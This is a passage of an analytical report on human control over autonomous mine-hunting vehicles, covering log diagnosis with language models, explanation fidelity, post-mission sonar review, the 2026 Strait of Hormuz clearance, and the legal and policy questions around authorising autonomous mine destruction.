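By 2026, researchers were connecting language models more closely to structured data. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives several models simple roles and links them to an ontology, an organised store of facts about vehicles and missions. In simulation, the system judges whether a vehicle can do a mission, plans it and carries it out, and an operator can take part. The system does more planning than explaining, but the ontology ties the models' answers to known facts, which matters for explanations too.

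In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) of NATO's underwater research centre see reading logs and diagnosing faults as the most promising near-term use of language models. In a typical case they describe, a sensor program restarts, the acoustic link gets worse, and the sonar that measures speed over the seabed sometimes loses contact with the bottom. Each problem is manageable alone, but together they cast doubt on the navigation, and the operator has to work out which came first. They suggest that a language model could build a timeline from the logs and rank possible causes. It could also run on the vehicle and help choose what to send over the slow acoustic link.

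They do not think current models are predictable enough to control a vehicle, partly because the models are weak at reasoning about cause and time. Fault diagnosis, the use they favour most, also requires this kind of reasoning, so the same weakness affects it. They propose basing the model's output on machine-readable logs and having people review it. This is sensible because an operator can check a timeline against the time stamps, and a ranked list of causes is less misleading than a single confident answer.

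The paper presents no experiments. It proposes measuring how quickly operators diagnose a fault and how hard they have to work, which would be a better test than asking whether they like the text. Measuring how often their diagnosis is correct would also help. Newer models would probably write better explanations than the small models from 2024, but they still could not reliably identify a cause the vehicle never logged.

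### Checking whether the reason is the real one

An explanation has fidelity if it gives the software's actual reason. None of the measures used in these studies tests this directly. A surrogate's accuracy measures how often it predicts the vehicle's behaviour, but a surrogate can predict correctly for the wrong reason. If every keep-out zone in the training missions surrounded a rock, a surrogate that relied on the obstacle flag and one that relied on the zone could make identical predictions. More missions of the same kind would not reveal which of the two the software relied on.

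A surrogate can also score highly overall but get brief, important events wrong. A 5-kilometre lane takes about 56 minutes, including the 2-minute detour. A surrogate that predicted "survey" throughout would be 96 per cent accurate but would miss the detour, the only event that needed explaining.

A more direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the vehicle acts differently. Engineers could replay the detour in a simulator with the obstacle removed. If the vehicle still left its lane, the obstacle was not the deciding reason. They could then restore the obstacle and remove the keep-out zone. These replays require a simulator that runs the same control software and a log detailed enough to recreate the situation. They would also be a good way to check a language model's "what if" answers, which Gavriilidis and colleagues compared only with answers from another language model.

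Another approach is to take the reason from the planning software. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) do this for surface ships. Their collision-avoidance software gives each possible course penalties for factors such as collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation and changing speed, then selects the course with the lowest total. To explain the choice, their method compares it with an alternative, such as the original route, and identifies the penalty that the chosen course reduces most. The explanation uses terms a ship's officer would use, such as the closest distance to another vessel.

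An AUV that weighs its behaviours, as the IvP Helm does, could use the same method. For each behaviour, the software would calculate

*w* × (*f*(chosen route) − *f*(alternative)),

where *f* is the behaviour's score and *w* its weight. The weighted scores for the detour might look like this, with a higher total being better:

| Behaviour | Stay on lane | Detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lane | 100 | 70 | −30 |
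| Avoid the obstacle | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Stay out of the zone | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Total | 180 | 210 | +30 |

The keep-out zone makes the largest difference, so the explanation would name it. Removing one row at a time from the table confirms this. The detour is still better by 20 points without the obstacle, but staying on the lane is better by 20 without the zone. A crew with this table would know to check the zone, whereas the 2023 surrogate would have led them to look for a rock.

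The vehicle has to log these scores, or enough data to recalculate them. Looking only at the largest difference can be misleading, because sometimes several small differences together determine the decision. The method also does not suit a neural network whose internal calculations have no readable parts. Even so, where the control software calculates separate scores, logging them is better than training a surrogate to estimate them afterwards.

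Four experienced ship's officers tried Jose and colleagues' system on simulated encounters. They generally found the comparisons useful, especially with several ships nearby, but the explanations gave them more to read before acting. An analyst looking at a log after a dive has more time, so this drawback matters less for mine hunting. In one encounter, three of the four officers rejected the proposed manoeuvre even with an explanation, because they wanted to talk to the other ships first. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that the explanations did not simply persuade people to agree.

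None of these studies identifies its participants as naval mine-hunting operators. The closest may be an army officer in Johnson's second experiment, who quickly understood the mine scenario from the replay without any story. The others were mostly engineers, researchers and civilian operators, who usually watched short simulated missions. No participant had to explain one odd turn in 18 hours of data, as a naval analyst may have to.

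A faithful explanation can also rest on a false reading. If a school of fish set off the obstacle flag, "the vehicle turned to avoid an obstacle" could accurately describe why the software turned the vehicle, even though there was nothing on the seabed to avoid. The analyst has to check the sensor data as well as the explanation to find this out.

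## Reviewing the mission and declaring the water safe

Once the crew know where the vehicle went and why, they have to find out how much of the seabed its sonar searched and what is lying there. They do this in post-mission analysis, which runs from copying the data to advising the commander on whether ships may pass. After a dive with little or no communication with the vehicle, this analysis is also the first chance for a person to catch most mistakes.

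### How long the review takes

The crew copy the data, then check the navigation and image quality before judging the contacts, because analysts may have to discard contacts from blurred images.

The table estimates the work after the 18.5-hour dive in paired lanes. The assumptions are illustrative.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | 1 terabyte over a 1-gigabit cable | 2.2 |
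| Check navigation and image quality | 1 minute per kilometre of lane | 1.7 |
| Judge the software's 204 marks | 30 seconds each | 1.7 |
| Look through all the images | 7,000 screens at 15 seconds each | 29 |

A crew that looks only at the software's marks finishes in 5.6 hours, less than a third as long as the dive. A crew that also looks through all the images needs about 35 hours, which is nearly twice as long as the dive and more than four eight-hour shifts. If the vehicle dived every day, a small team would soon have a backlog. But inspecting all 204 contacts with a tethered vehicle would take 102 hours, so it is worth having analysts shorten the list.

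Uncrewed systems need fewer people than a traditional minehunter. According to a BBC report relayed in Vesti.bg's *Невидимата война в Ормузкия проток*, shifts of 20 operators on shore can do work that used to take a crew of about 80. Those 20 run the whole system, so only some of them would be analysts. Steve Prest, who introduced uncrewed mine hunting in the Royal Navy, expects AI to analyse the data during the search, so that crews no longer have to wait for the vehicle to return. With an AUV, a full check would still have to wait for recovery because the acoustic link is slow.

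### Planned and achieved coverage

When the vehicle surfaces, a satellite fix shows how far its own position estimate has drifted. If the drift is 20 metres after 100 kilometres and built up evenly, the vehicle was about 10 metres off halfway through, and the crew can correct its track and contacts accordingly. But the whole error may have come from ten minutes when the speed-measuring sonar lost the seabed, so an analyst has to check the log for such gaps. Rocks imaged from two lanes provide another check, because any difference between their recorded positions must come from navigation error.

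The crew can then map the achieved coverage, meaning the seabed that the sonar imaged well enough to show a mine. The planner of the example box assumed a sonar range of 75 metres. Suppose the images show that the sonar reached only 65 metres in the second half of the dive. The vehicle then missed nearly a tenth of that half of the box, in 15 strips that are each 5 kilometres long and 5 or 10 metres wide.

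Across the whole box, the clearance level drops from 85 to 80 per cent, and the risk to the first ship rises from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. If the commander had accepted a 5 per cent risk, the search would still meet that limit. But a ship in the badly searched half would face a risk of about 6 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent in the other half. The simplest solution is to send ships through the better-searched half.

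If ships need the full width, the vehicle has to go back. Each new lane can fill at most two of the strips, so filling them all takes eight lanes and 7.4 hours. A planner who had assumed a range of 65 metres from the start would have needed only two extra lanes, or less than two hours.

The next plan should therefore use the shorter range, allow for the navigation error the crew measured, and assume a lower detection probability wherever the images were poor. Planners should be slower to relax these settings after a good day, since the usable range at one site can more than double within a week.

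### Replaying the dive

Mission replay software shows the vehicle's track on a map with a time slider. A reviewer can stop at any moment and see the vehicle's depth, speed, active behaviour, faults, messages and sonar image, if the vehicle logged them. This is much quicker than matching separate log files by their time stamps.

In the earlier example of the 30-metre detour, a reviewer would move the slider to 14:32:20 and see the obstacle flag come on. If the map also showed the misplaced keep-out zone, the reviewer might notice that the track followed the zone's edge. The IvP Helm's log viewer, alogview, can also show how the vehicle's behaviours scored the possible headings and speeds, so the reviewer could see which behaviour had pushed the vehicle off its lane.

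A replay normally shows the track the vehicle estimated, so the crew should correct any navigation error before relying on it. A replay cannot show what the software would have done in other circumstances; that requires a simulator.

### Judging the contacts

Analysts next decide which contacts look like mines. They may accept or reject the software's marks too readily, so it helps to have two people search the same images independently. If the first marks *n*<sub>1</sub> objects, the second marks *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* of these are the same, then the estimated number of mine-like objects visible in the images is

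*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*.

Suppose two analysts mark 30 and 28 objects, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 35, and together they marked 34, so they probably missed about one. This estimate is probably too low, because an object that is hard for one analyst to see is usually hard for the other too. It also leaves out mines that the sonar did not show.

An earlier survey can save far more time. Suppose a peacetime archive lists 200 harmless objects in the box, and 180 of the software's 200 false contacts match one of them. That leaves only 24 contacts to inspect, which cuts a tethered vehicle's work from 102 hours to 12.

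An analyst may mistake a new mine for an old rock nearby. If analysts treat any contact within 20 metres of an archived object as the same object, the circles around the 200 archived objects cover about 2.5 per cent of the box, so a randomly placed mine has about a 2.5 per cent chance of falling inside one. With a matching distance of 40 metres, which poor navigation might require, the chance is about 10 per cent. It would be higher still if an enemy deliberately laid mines among rocks. Analysts can reduce the danger by comparing the images as well as the positions.

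After identification, the crew should add the harmless objects to the archive and pass the software's mistakes, especially any missed mines, to the engineers who retrain it.

### Errors that review catches too late, or never

Some faults are obvious once the data is reviewed, but by then the whole mission has been wasted. Spendley and Johnston's *Demining Hormuz* describes a 2025 US Navy briefing about the uncrewed surface boats that tow mine-hunting sonar. On several hunts the sonar recorded nothing, and the crews found out only during post-mission analysis. Surface boats are much easier to contact than an AUV, so the same fault could easily go unnoticed during an AUV's dive.

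Operators responded by running shorter missions, which limits how much work one fault can destroy but takes more time overall. Each boat mission needed more than four hours of maintenance beforehand and another hour and a half of calibration after launch, so splitting one long mission into four would add over 16 hours of preparation. For an AUV, a less time-consuming safeguard would be to report in its status messages how much sonar data it stored in the past hour. That takes only a few bits and would reveal an empty recording, though not a blurred one.

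Some missed mines leave nothing in the sonar record for an analyst to find, because they were buried or laid after the vehicle passed. If a vehicle is lost, its sonar record is usually lost too. According to the BBC report, Iran pulled a large American AUV made by Anduril out of the strait in September 2026, and crews can wipe a captured drone's disks remotely. Wiping the disks protects secrets, but the crew still have to treat the drone's lanes as unsearched.

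### Official tests of Knifefish

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, assessed both the vehicle and the post-mission review in its trial of Knifefish, the AUV with sonar for finding buried mines. DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV* describes 12 missions near the entrance to Boston harbour in May 2019, with trained Navy operators and dummy versions of foreign mines. Each system has two vehicles and an analysis station that uses machine learning to process the sonar data after the vehicles are recovered.

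DOT&E concluded that Knifefish needed further development to be effective in its intended use. Hardware failures ended two sorties early. Hardware and software faults at the analysis station then delayed the review, so a crew could have had all the data on board and still been unable to advise the commander.

The Navy tested the vehicle in conditions similar to those in which the developers had trained its recognition software, and with some of the same types of mine, so DOT&E could not judge how it would perform in unfamiliar waters. The trial also produced no data on how well the system distinguished mines from harmless objects, which largely determines how much work analysts face. DOT&E could not fully assess how detection changed with burial depth, so planners could not use the results to estimate the share of mines the system would miss no matter how many times it looked.

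These findings are seven years old, and the Navy planned to upgrade and retest Knifefish before putting it into service, so they are more useful for deciding what a test should measure than for judging how the vehicle performed in 2026.

Official evidence on the ships that carry much of the newer equipment is also limited. According to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, the Navy ran no operational tests of these ships with their mine-hunting package in fiscal year 2025. In June 2025, the Secretary of the Navy certified them to replace the older minesweepers in the Middle East. In a March 2026 report quoted by Military Times (2026), DOT&E still found too little data to judge the package's effectiveness, though the missing data concerned its helicopter systems.

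### The search of the Strait of Hormuz

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the start of mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz on 11 April 2026. Two destroyers passed through the strait that day, and underwater drones were to join the mission within days, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

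DefenseScoop noted that CENTCOM did not identify the drones. Israel Hayom (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, names two AUVs (the MK18 Mod 2 Kingfish and the Knifefish) and an uncrewed boat towing the AQS-20 sonar. The boat scanned a strip about 30 metres wide on each pass. Each of the strait's two main traffic lanes is about 2 nautical miles wide, so one boat would need more than 120 passes to cover a single lane once.

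The work took about four and a half months, probably in part because of the fighting, since small teams worked from inflatable boats, mostly at night. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* notes that the three ships normally assigned to mine countermeasures in the Gulf had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June.

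US officials told Axios that the underwater drones had found more than 100 objects that might be mines (Axios' *Trump* (2026)). Analysts had presumably already rejected many others. At the example box's rate of 20 false contacts per square kilometre, a 3-kilometre stretch of one traffic lane would produce over 200 of them.

Accounts of the next step differ. Axios reports that the military hired private companies to remove or detonate the mines, while Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, credited Navy divers, SEALs and aircraft from four services. Both may be true, but they leave it unclear who confirmed that each object was a mine.

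The public accounts omit the number of mines destroyed, the number of looks, the clearance level, the accepted risk and who analysed the sonar data. The Navy has good reason to keep some of this from Iran.

### Who declared the strait clear

President Trump announced on 18 August that all the mines had been removed or detonated. He repeated the claim on 25 August, attributing it to the Navy and limiting it to international waters. Later that week, Cooper made a statement that covered only the traffic separation scheme, the lanes that commercial ships have long used.

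The Joint Maritime Information Center, a multinational body that advises merchant ships, was more cautious. On the day of Trump's second announcement, it warned of drifting or uncharted mines "in and near" those lanes and kept its mine danger areas active (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Says U.S. Navy Has Cleared All Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). Two days later, it repeated the warning and said survey work was continuing (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*).

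The difference in area explains only part of this disagreement, since the centre's warning included the lanes. Timing may explain more, because a search shows the state of the seabed when the vehicle passed, and a drifting mine can enter a lane afterwards. A ship's captain needs to know whether the lane is safe now.

Stephen reports that shipping executives and security advisers told the Financial Times they were confident about the southern part of the strait, near Oman, but less sure of the rest. War-risk insurance had risen to as much as ten times its prewar price, although the increase also reflects the danger from missiles and drones.

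A declaration can also go out of date quickly. The search with 50-metre lanes left an average of 0.10 mines in the example box. If an enemy then laid one mine a month there unnoticed, the average would double in three days. Iran did try to lay more mines. In August, US forces struck launchers on Larak Island that were loaded with mine-carrying rockets, and on 29 November they destroyed a sea drone attempting to lay mines (Eurasia Review's *CENTCOM Forces Destroy Iranian Sea Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*).

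CENTCOM nevertheless maintained on 28 October that the main routes "have been cleared" and "remain so", citing thousands of safe crossings. Gulf News' *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'* notes that CENTCOM gave no details of individual ships or the period its count covered.

Safe crossings are useful evidence if the ships used the water in question. When *n* ships pass independently without hitting a mine, the risk per crossing is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. By late November, more than 4,000 ships had crossed under US protection, which would put the risk below 0.08 per cent. But before the August declaration, the US sent ships through the southern channel near Oman, so those crossings tested different water. Ships that follow the same track also test only the same narrow strip.

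Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) cites the maritime centre's advisory of 26 November, which said that no official or national authority had yet confirmed Iran's claims that tankers had hit mines. This supports CENTCOM's position, although it doesn't show that every mine is gone.

A more useful declaration would give the boundaries of the searched area, the date of the last search and the types of mine it could have found. It would also give an estimate of the remaining risk and the assumptions behind that estimate. A navy could give the full version to allied commanders and a shorter one to shipowners.

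### Records an inquiry would need

If a ship hit a mine in a cleared lane, investigators would have to work out whether the search had failed or the enemy had laid a new mine. They would need a different record to answer each of their questions.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Was the mine there during the search? | Dated sonar images of the spot, including any later surveys |
| Did the sonar have a usable view of it? | Full sonar data, raw navigation data and satellite fixes |
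| Did the software mark it? | Software version, threshold and all scores, including low ones |
| Did a person reject it? | Each analyst's decisions, with names, times and the images shown |
| Did the crew know about gaps? | The map of achieved coverage and the reasons for not searching again |
| Who accepted the risk? | The original order, the assumed number and types of mines, and the commander's signed decision |

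Crews are most likely to lose the records that seem useless at the time, such as low-scoring patches and rejected contacts. If a ship later hit a mine in water declared safe, investigators would need those records to tell whether the sonar, the software or an analyst had missed it. A list of confirmed mines would be of little help, because that mine would not be on it.

At a terabyte a day, the data from the 136 days between CENTCOM's first announcement and Trump's second declaration would fill about seven 20-terabyte hard disks, so storage is not a serious obstacle. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an enemy who saw the images needed to check an analyst's work could learn which mines the sonar can detect. Investigators with security clearance could examine the full record and publish only their findings, but the crew would have to preserve that record before anyone knew that a ship would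 be hit.

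## Authorising the destruction of a mine

Once analysts have reduced the sonar data to a list of likely mines, a crew has to deal with each one. Navies usually send a disposal vehicle, an underwater vehicle that carries a charge to destroy a mine. An explosion beside a pipeline or a diver is irreversible, unlike a missed strip of seabed, which a crew can search later.

### From a contact to an explosion

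SeaFox, a German-made mine disposal vehicle that about ten navies use, is 1.2 metres long and is connected to its ship by a fibre-optic cable. One version carries only sensors and is reusable. The other carries a 1.4-kilogram shaped charge, which concentrates its blast in one direction, and is destroyed along with the mine.

The crew first have to find the contact again. They send the SeaFox to the position the AUV recorded and search the last stretch with the SeaFox's own sonar. If the AUV's position was wrong by 10 metres and the SeaFox's is wrong by another 10, the object can be 20 metres from where the crew expect it. They will probably still find it on open sand, but among rocks they may find a different object instead.

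The operator then steers the vehicle around the object and looks on live video for fittings that a boulder or an oil drum would not have, such as lifting lugs or a sensor housing. In muddy water, the camera may show only part of the object at a time. If the crew sent the reusable version, they then have to launch an armed one and find the object again.

Next, the operator needs permission to fire. The rank of the person who gives it varies between navies and operations. That person has to know whether the object is a mine, whether divers are out of the water, whether ships have moved away, and whether the blast could damage anything nearby. Intelligence staff may want the mine intact. The video mainly helps identify the object, and the rest of the information comes from charts, radar, radio and the divers' supervisor.

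The safe distance depends more on the mine than on the charge. The peak pressure from an underwater explosion depends on

*W*<sup>1/3</sup> / *R*,

where *W* is the mass of explosive and *R* the distance. If a 1.4-kilogram charge sets off a mine with 500 kilograms of explosive, any given pressure reaches about seven times as far. The pressure that the charge alone would produce at 200 metres then extends to about 1.4 kilometres.

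With permission, the operator points the charge at the mine's explosive filling and fires it through the cable. Someone still has to check the result, because the charge may break the case open without setting off the explosive. A blast far bigger than the 1.4-kilogram charge could produce alone is good evidence that the mine detonated. If there is no such blast, the crew have to send another vehicle to look, because firing the charge destroys the SeaFox.

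### What the cable gives the operator

Compressed video needs roughly 5 million bits per second, so an acoustic modem that sends 1,000 bits per second would take 83 minutes to send one second of video. An untethered vehicle could still send a small image in a minute or two, but the operator could not adjust the vehicle's position and immediately see the object from a better angle.

The cable also lets the operator hold fire at the last moment, for example if a fishing boat appears on the radar. Without a cable, the effect of a lost message depends on how the navy has arranged consent. A vehicle that needs permission to fire will leave an unfired charge beside the mine, which is inconvenient, but one that fires unless stopped may cause an explosion the operator tried to prevent. A single order to stop would usually fail on a link as poor as those at 1 kilometre off La Spezia, so a power to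 override is much weaker under water than it sounds.

A SeaFox works only within about a kilometre of its ship, so the ship has to come close to the minefield. VideoRay's *Breaching the Barriers* (2026), a sponsored interview, describes an uncrewed boat that launches, operates and recovers a tethered vehicle beyond the horizon. The cable runs only to the boat, and the operators stay at a safer distance. VideoRay says it demonstrated this with the boat's maker, AEVEX, in a challenge set by the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit. An enemy could jam the link between the boat and the operators, but the arrangement keeps people away from the mines and still gives them live video.

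### Combined search and destruction

HII and Thales announced in November 2026 that they had demonstrated "end-to-end" autonomous mine countermeasures. According to their press release in Seapower Magazine, a REMUS 620 AUV searched for contacts, and operators classified and located them using Thales' recognition software. Thales' ANGLER disposal system and a remotely operated vehicle then found the contacts again and identified them visually.

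The demonstration linked several vehicles through one portable command centre, and people took part in at least the classification. The companies describe the last step as "providing the means to engage and neutralize the identified mine", which describes what the equipment can do. They do not mention a detonation in that step or say who would approve one. A person probably approves each engagement, given the remotely operated vehicle, but the companies do not say so there.

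Vatn Systems (2026), an American company, went further in July when it announced SIGURD, which it called the first all-in-one autonomous system for detecting and engaging mines. SIGURD uses two versions of a small AUV, the Skelmir S6, one to search for mines and the other to destroy them. The search version carries side-scan sonar and can cover about 30 nautical miles in 6 hours. The shortest plan for the 2 by 5 kilometre box has 54 nautical miles of lanes, so it would take two search vehicles, or two dives by one. The other version uses a forward-looking sensor to home in on the mine.

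Vatn said that SIGURD had detected and intercepted inert mines, and that it expected the system to be deployable by the end of 2026. Its chief executive, Nelson Mills, said the first interception came eight weeks after the concept, according to Defense Daily's *Vatn Rapidly Develops Autonomous UUV For Mine Countermeasures*. The company's announcement does not give the number of runs, misses or approaches to the wrong object, and intercepting an inert mine is not evidence that the charge can destroy a live one. Marine Technology News' *Vatn Systems Launches Autonomous Mine Countermeasure System* (2026) repeats the company's wording almost exactly, so it is not independent confirmation.

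Operators of Vatn's vehicle can choose between a "human-in-the-loop approach" and a "fully autonomous engagement mode", both for use against "confirmed targets". Vatn does not say whether a person or software confirms the target. If an analyst picks one contact from the sonar images and the vehicle only swims to it and explodes, a person has chosen the target, though perhaps hours earlier. If software confirms the target, no person has made that choice. The company also does not explain how an operator's approval would reach a submerged vehicle.

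Other programmes use the word "autonomous" just as loosely. Kongsberg's *Maritime Mine Counter Measures* describes a "fully autonomous" Norwegian capability in development, in which uncrewed boats carry disposal systems into the minefield and launch them there. DE&S, Britain's defence procurement body, applies the term in *Autonomous Mine-Hunting Systems* to uncrewed boats that can detect and defeat mines. Neither description specifies who decides whether to fire, since a boat can steer itself while a person many kilometres away watches the video and makes that decision.

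### The American directive and its exemptions

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it.

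The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a survey AUV. It also exempts munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones, and this exemption seems to cover a SeaFox.

The list of exemptions also includes "mines" and "unexploded explosive ordnance". This more likely exempts the mines themselves than mine clearance, because most of the list consists of kinds of weapon and platform. Without an exemption, a naval mine would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon rather well, because it attacks ships that nobody has individually selected. On this reading, a vehicle that destroys mines would need a different exemption.

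| How the charge reaches the mine | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator steers it there by cable | Manually guided munition | Directive does not apply |
| An operator selects one contact, and the vehicle homes in on it | Semi-autonomous weapon | Not required if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| The vehicle attacks whatever its software identifies as a mine | Autonomous weapon | Required before development and before fielding |

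Which of the last two rows applies depends on how specific the order is. Under the directive, an operator who names only a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, has not selected a target. Presumably, an order to destroy "the contact at this position" would select a target, but an order to destroy "any mine in this box" would not.

If US forces bought SIGURD and its autonomous mode let the software choose targets, the system would need senior review even if crews never used that mode. Three senior officials have to approve such a weapon at each stage. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", and mines in the Strait of Hormuz would be an obvious reason to request a waiver.

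The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against time-critical or saturation attacks by striking objects, such as incoming missiles. Clearing a channel would not normally qualify, since destroying a mine on the seabed is not usually urgent. A navy could instead argue that a disposal charge is exempt because it is a tool, not a weapon. That is plausible for a charge that a diver places, but less so for a vehicle that finds its own target and explodes.

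An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, environment or targets change substantially. One of the US Navy's suppliers has promised that retraining to switch from Russian mines in the Baltic to Iranian ones in Hormuz would take a week. That switch could change all three at once, and a week would leave little time for a serious review on top of the testing.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (a September deadline) and yearly reviews after that. An update could change the exemptions as well as the approval process.

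The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to anticipate "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That wording leaves it unclear whether destroying a mine would count as a critical decision.

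### Treaties and allied policy

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to check whether the use of any new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

A new disposal vehicle would fall under these reviews if the navy treats it as a weapon. Its intended target, a mine, would raise few problems, but the lawyers would need to know how often the software attacks something else. In its 2019 trial of Knifefish, for example, the US Navy did not collect the data needed to work this out.

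The 1907 Hague Convention on automatic submarine contact mines regulates how states lay mines. It restricts drifting mines and requires moored ones to become harmless if they break loose. Belligerents must warn shipping of danger zones as soon as military needs allow, and must help remove the mines after the war. The convention does not regulate how anyone destroys a mine or whether a person must approve the destruction.

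The convention also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss. This clause may still matter, because an untethered disposal vehicle that runs out of battery and sinks with a live charge comes close to that description. The charge should disarm itself when the mission fails, whether or not lawyers would call the vehicle a torpedo.

British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government accepts that this can mean supervising the weapons in real time or controlling them through limits set beforehand. An untethered disposal vehicle could therefore comply even if no one approves each shot live, provided its limits suit the waters it works in.

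NATO has no common rule that a person must approve each engagement, but its 2021 principles for artificial intelligence say that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is hard to do if the vehicle is out of acoustic contact. In practice, the vehicle would have to stop itself whenever it lost contact or reached a limit.

At the end of 2026, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them. Government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the UN conference in November, according to Anews. Nearly 100 countries then pressed for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so it left the instrument's legal status open.

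The usual description of autonomous weapons in these talks closely matches the American definition. It doesn't cover a tethered SeaFox. It does cover a vehicle that chooses which mines to destroy, unless the drafters use the word "lethal" to exclude weapons aimed only at objects. According to Anews, the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. A mine-destroying vehicle would most likely be among those restricted.

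### Whether a mine is an easy target

Supporters of autonomous disposal can point out that a mine is an object with no crew and no civilian use, and that destroying it protects civilian ships as well as warships. An enemy's mine is also a lawful target because of what it is, so nobody has to judge how its owner is using it. Much of the moral objection to autonomous weapons is about software deciding to kill people, which mine disposal does not involve.

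This is true of mines, but the vehicle attacks whatever its software classifies as a mine. Suppose a disposal vehicle visits all 204 contacts in the example box and correctly classifies 95 per cent of the 4 mines and 99 per cent of the 200 harmless objects. On average, it will attack 3.8 mines and 2 harmless objects, so about a third of its charges will be used on harmless objects.

Most of the harmless contacts it attacks will be rocks, and the navy will have wasted a vehicle. But if one harmless contact in 50 is something worth protecting, such as a wreck or a cable, the vehicle will hit one about once every 25 searches. The true rate could well be higher, because the vehicle is more likely to mistake an object for a mine if it resembles one, and a length of pipe looks much more like a cylindrical mine than a boulder does. A wreck may need protecting because it contains fuel, old ammunition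 or the remains of its crew.

Operators can prevent some of these mistakes before launch by drawing no-fire zones around charted cables, pipelines and wrecks. This takes little effort and is worth doing, as long as the zones allow for navigation error, but it does not protect objects missing from the chart.

Destroying a correctly identified mine can still cause harm. A mine 5 metres from a gas pipeline would get the same high recognition score as one on empty sand. In August 2019, a NATO unit blew up 42 British wartime mines in a protected area of the German Baltic, and veterinarians later found blast injuries in ten dead harbour porpoises. Better recognition software would have made no difference, because the targets were real mines and people had approved their destruction.

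The strongest reason for a person to decide at the moment of firing is that divers or ships may have entered the area. A fishing boat at 5 knots covers 37 kilometres in four hours, so water that was empty when the disposal vehicle dived may be busy by the time it reaches the mine. The vehicle's forward-looking sensor cannot replace a ship's radar, and it cannot detect a change in a dive team's schedule. An analyst who identifies a mine from an image in the morning cannot confirm from that image that the area will be clear in the afternoon.

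Human approval also takes little time. If a commander spends ten minutes on each of the 4 mines, that adds 40 minutes to the 102 hours of inspections with a tethered vehicle. There is hardly any reason to proceed without a person's approval when a communications link is available.

The case for autonomous firing is stronger where no link is possible, for instance because an enemy would attack any boat that stayed near the minefield. Even then, the vehicle could attach its charge and leave, and a person could check the images and the surrounding water before firing the charge with a coded acoustic signal. Divers already place charges and fire them from a distance. The signal might have to be sent many times over a poor link, but a failed attempt would only delay the detonation.

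### Mines in neutral waters

Mines can also be laid in or drift into the waters of a state that is not fighting. A foreign navy may have no right to destroy a mine there, even if the mine is real and the sea around it is empty.

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept 22 mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage and deaths, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court also ruled that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. The case arose in peacetime, but a navy that clears a neutral state's waters without permission during a war faces much the same objection.

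The Strait of Hormuz is so narrow at one point that Iranian and Omani territorial waters cover its whole width. Ships have a right to pass through, but lawyers can dispute whether that includes a right to set off explosives on the seabed. Software can keep a disposal vehicle on one side of a line on the chart, but before anyone launches it, governments must settle whether Oman has agreed to explosions in its waters.

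## Whether control before and after the dive is meaningful

People exercise most of their control over an AUV before it dives and after it surfaces. Researchers disagree about whether this control is meaningful. Some think good instructions before the dive can be enough, while others want a person to take part in the system's individual decisions.

### Five patterns of control

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns of control, each requiring something different from the person in charge.

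| Pattern | What people need | Nearest case in mine hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | Situation awareness, an accurate picture of what the vehicle is doing now | An operator steers a disposal vehicle by cable |
| 2. Distributed real-time | The same picture, held jointly by a team | A cable operator, a radar operator and a commander agree to fire |
| 3. Prior | Anticipatory awareness, the ability to foresee the situations the vehicle will meet | An AUV follows fixed lanes |
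| 4. Goal-based | Anticipatory awareness, plus an understanding of how the software turns goals into actions | An AUV changes its lanes and adds its own inspections |
| 5. Human-machine teaming | Trust that the person has good reason for, built up over time | None yet |

The last column is an inference. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the patterns with aerial drones and with robot dogs that search a house, but they name the underwater environment as a reason for using prior control. Their other reasons are a need for silence, events too fast for people to follow, and too many robots for people to steer.

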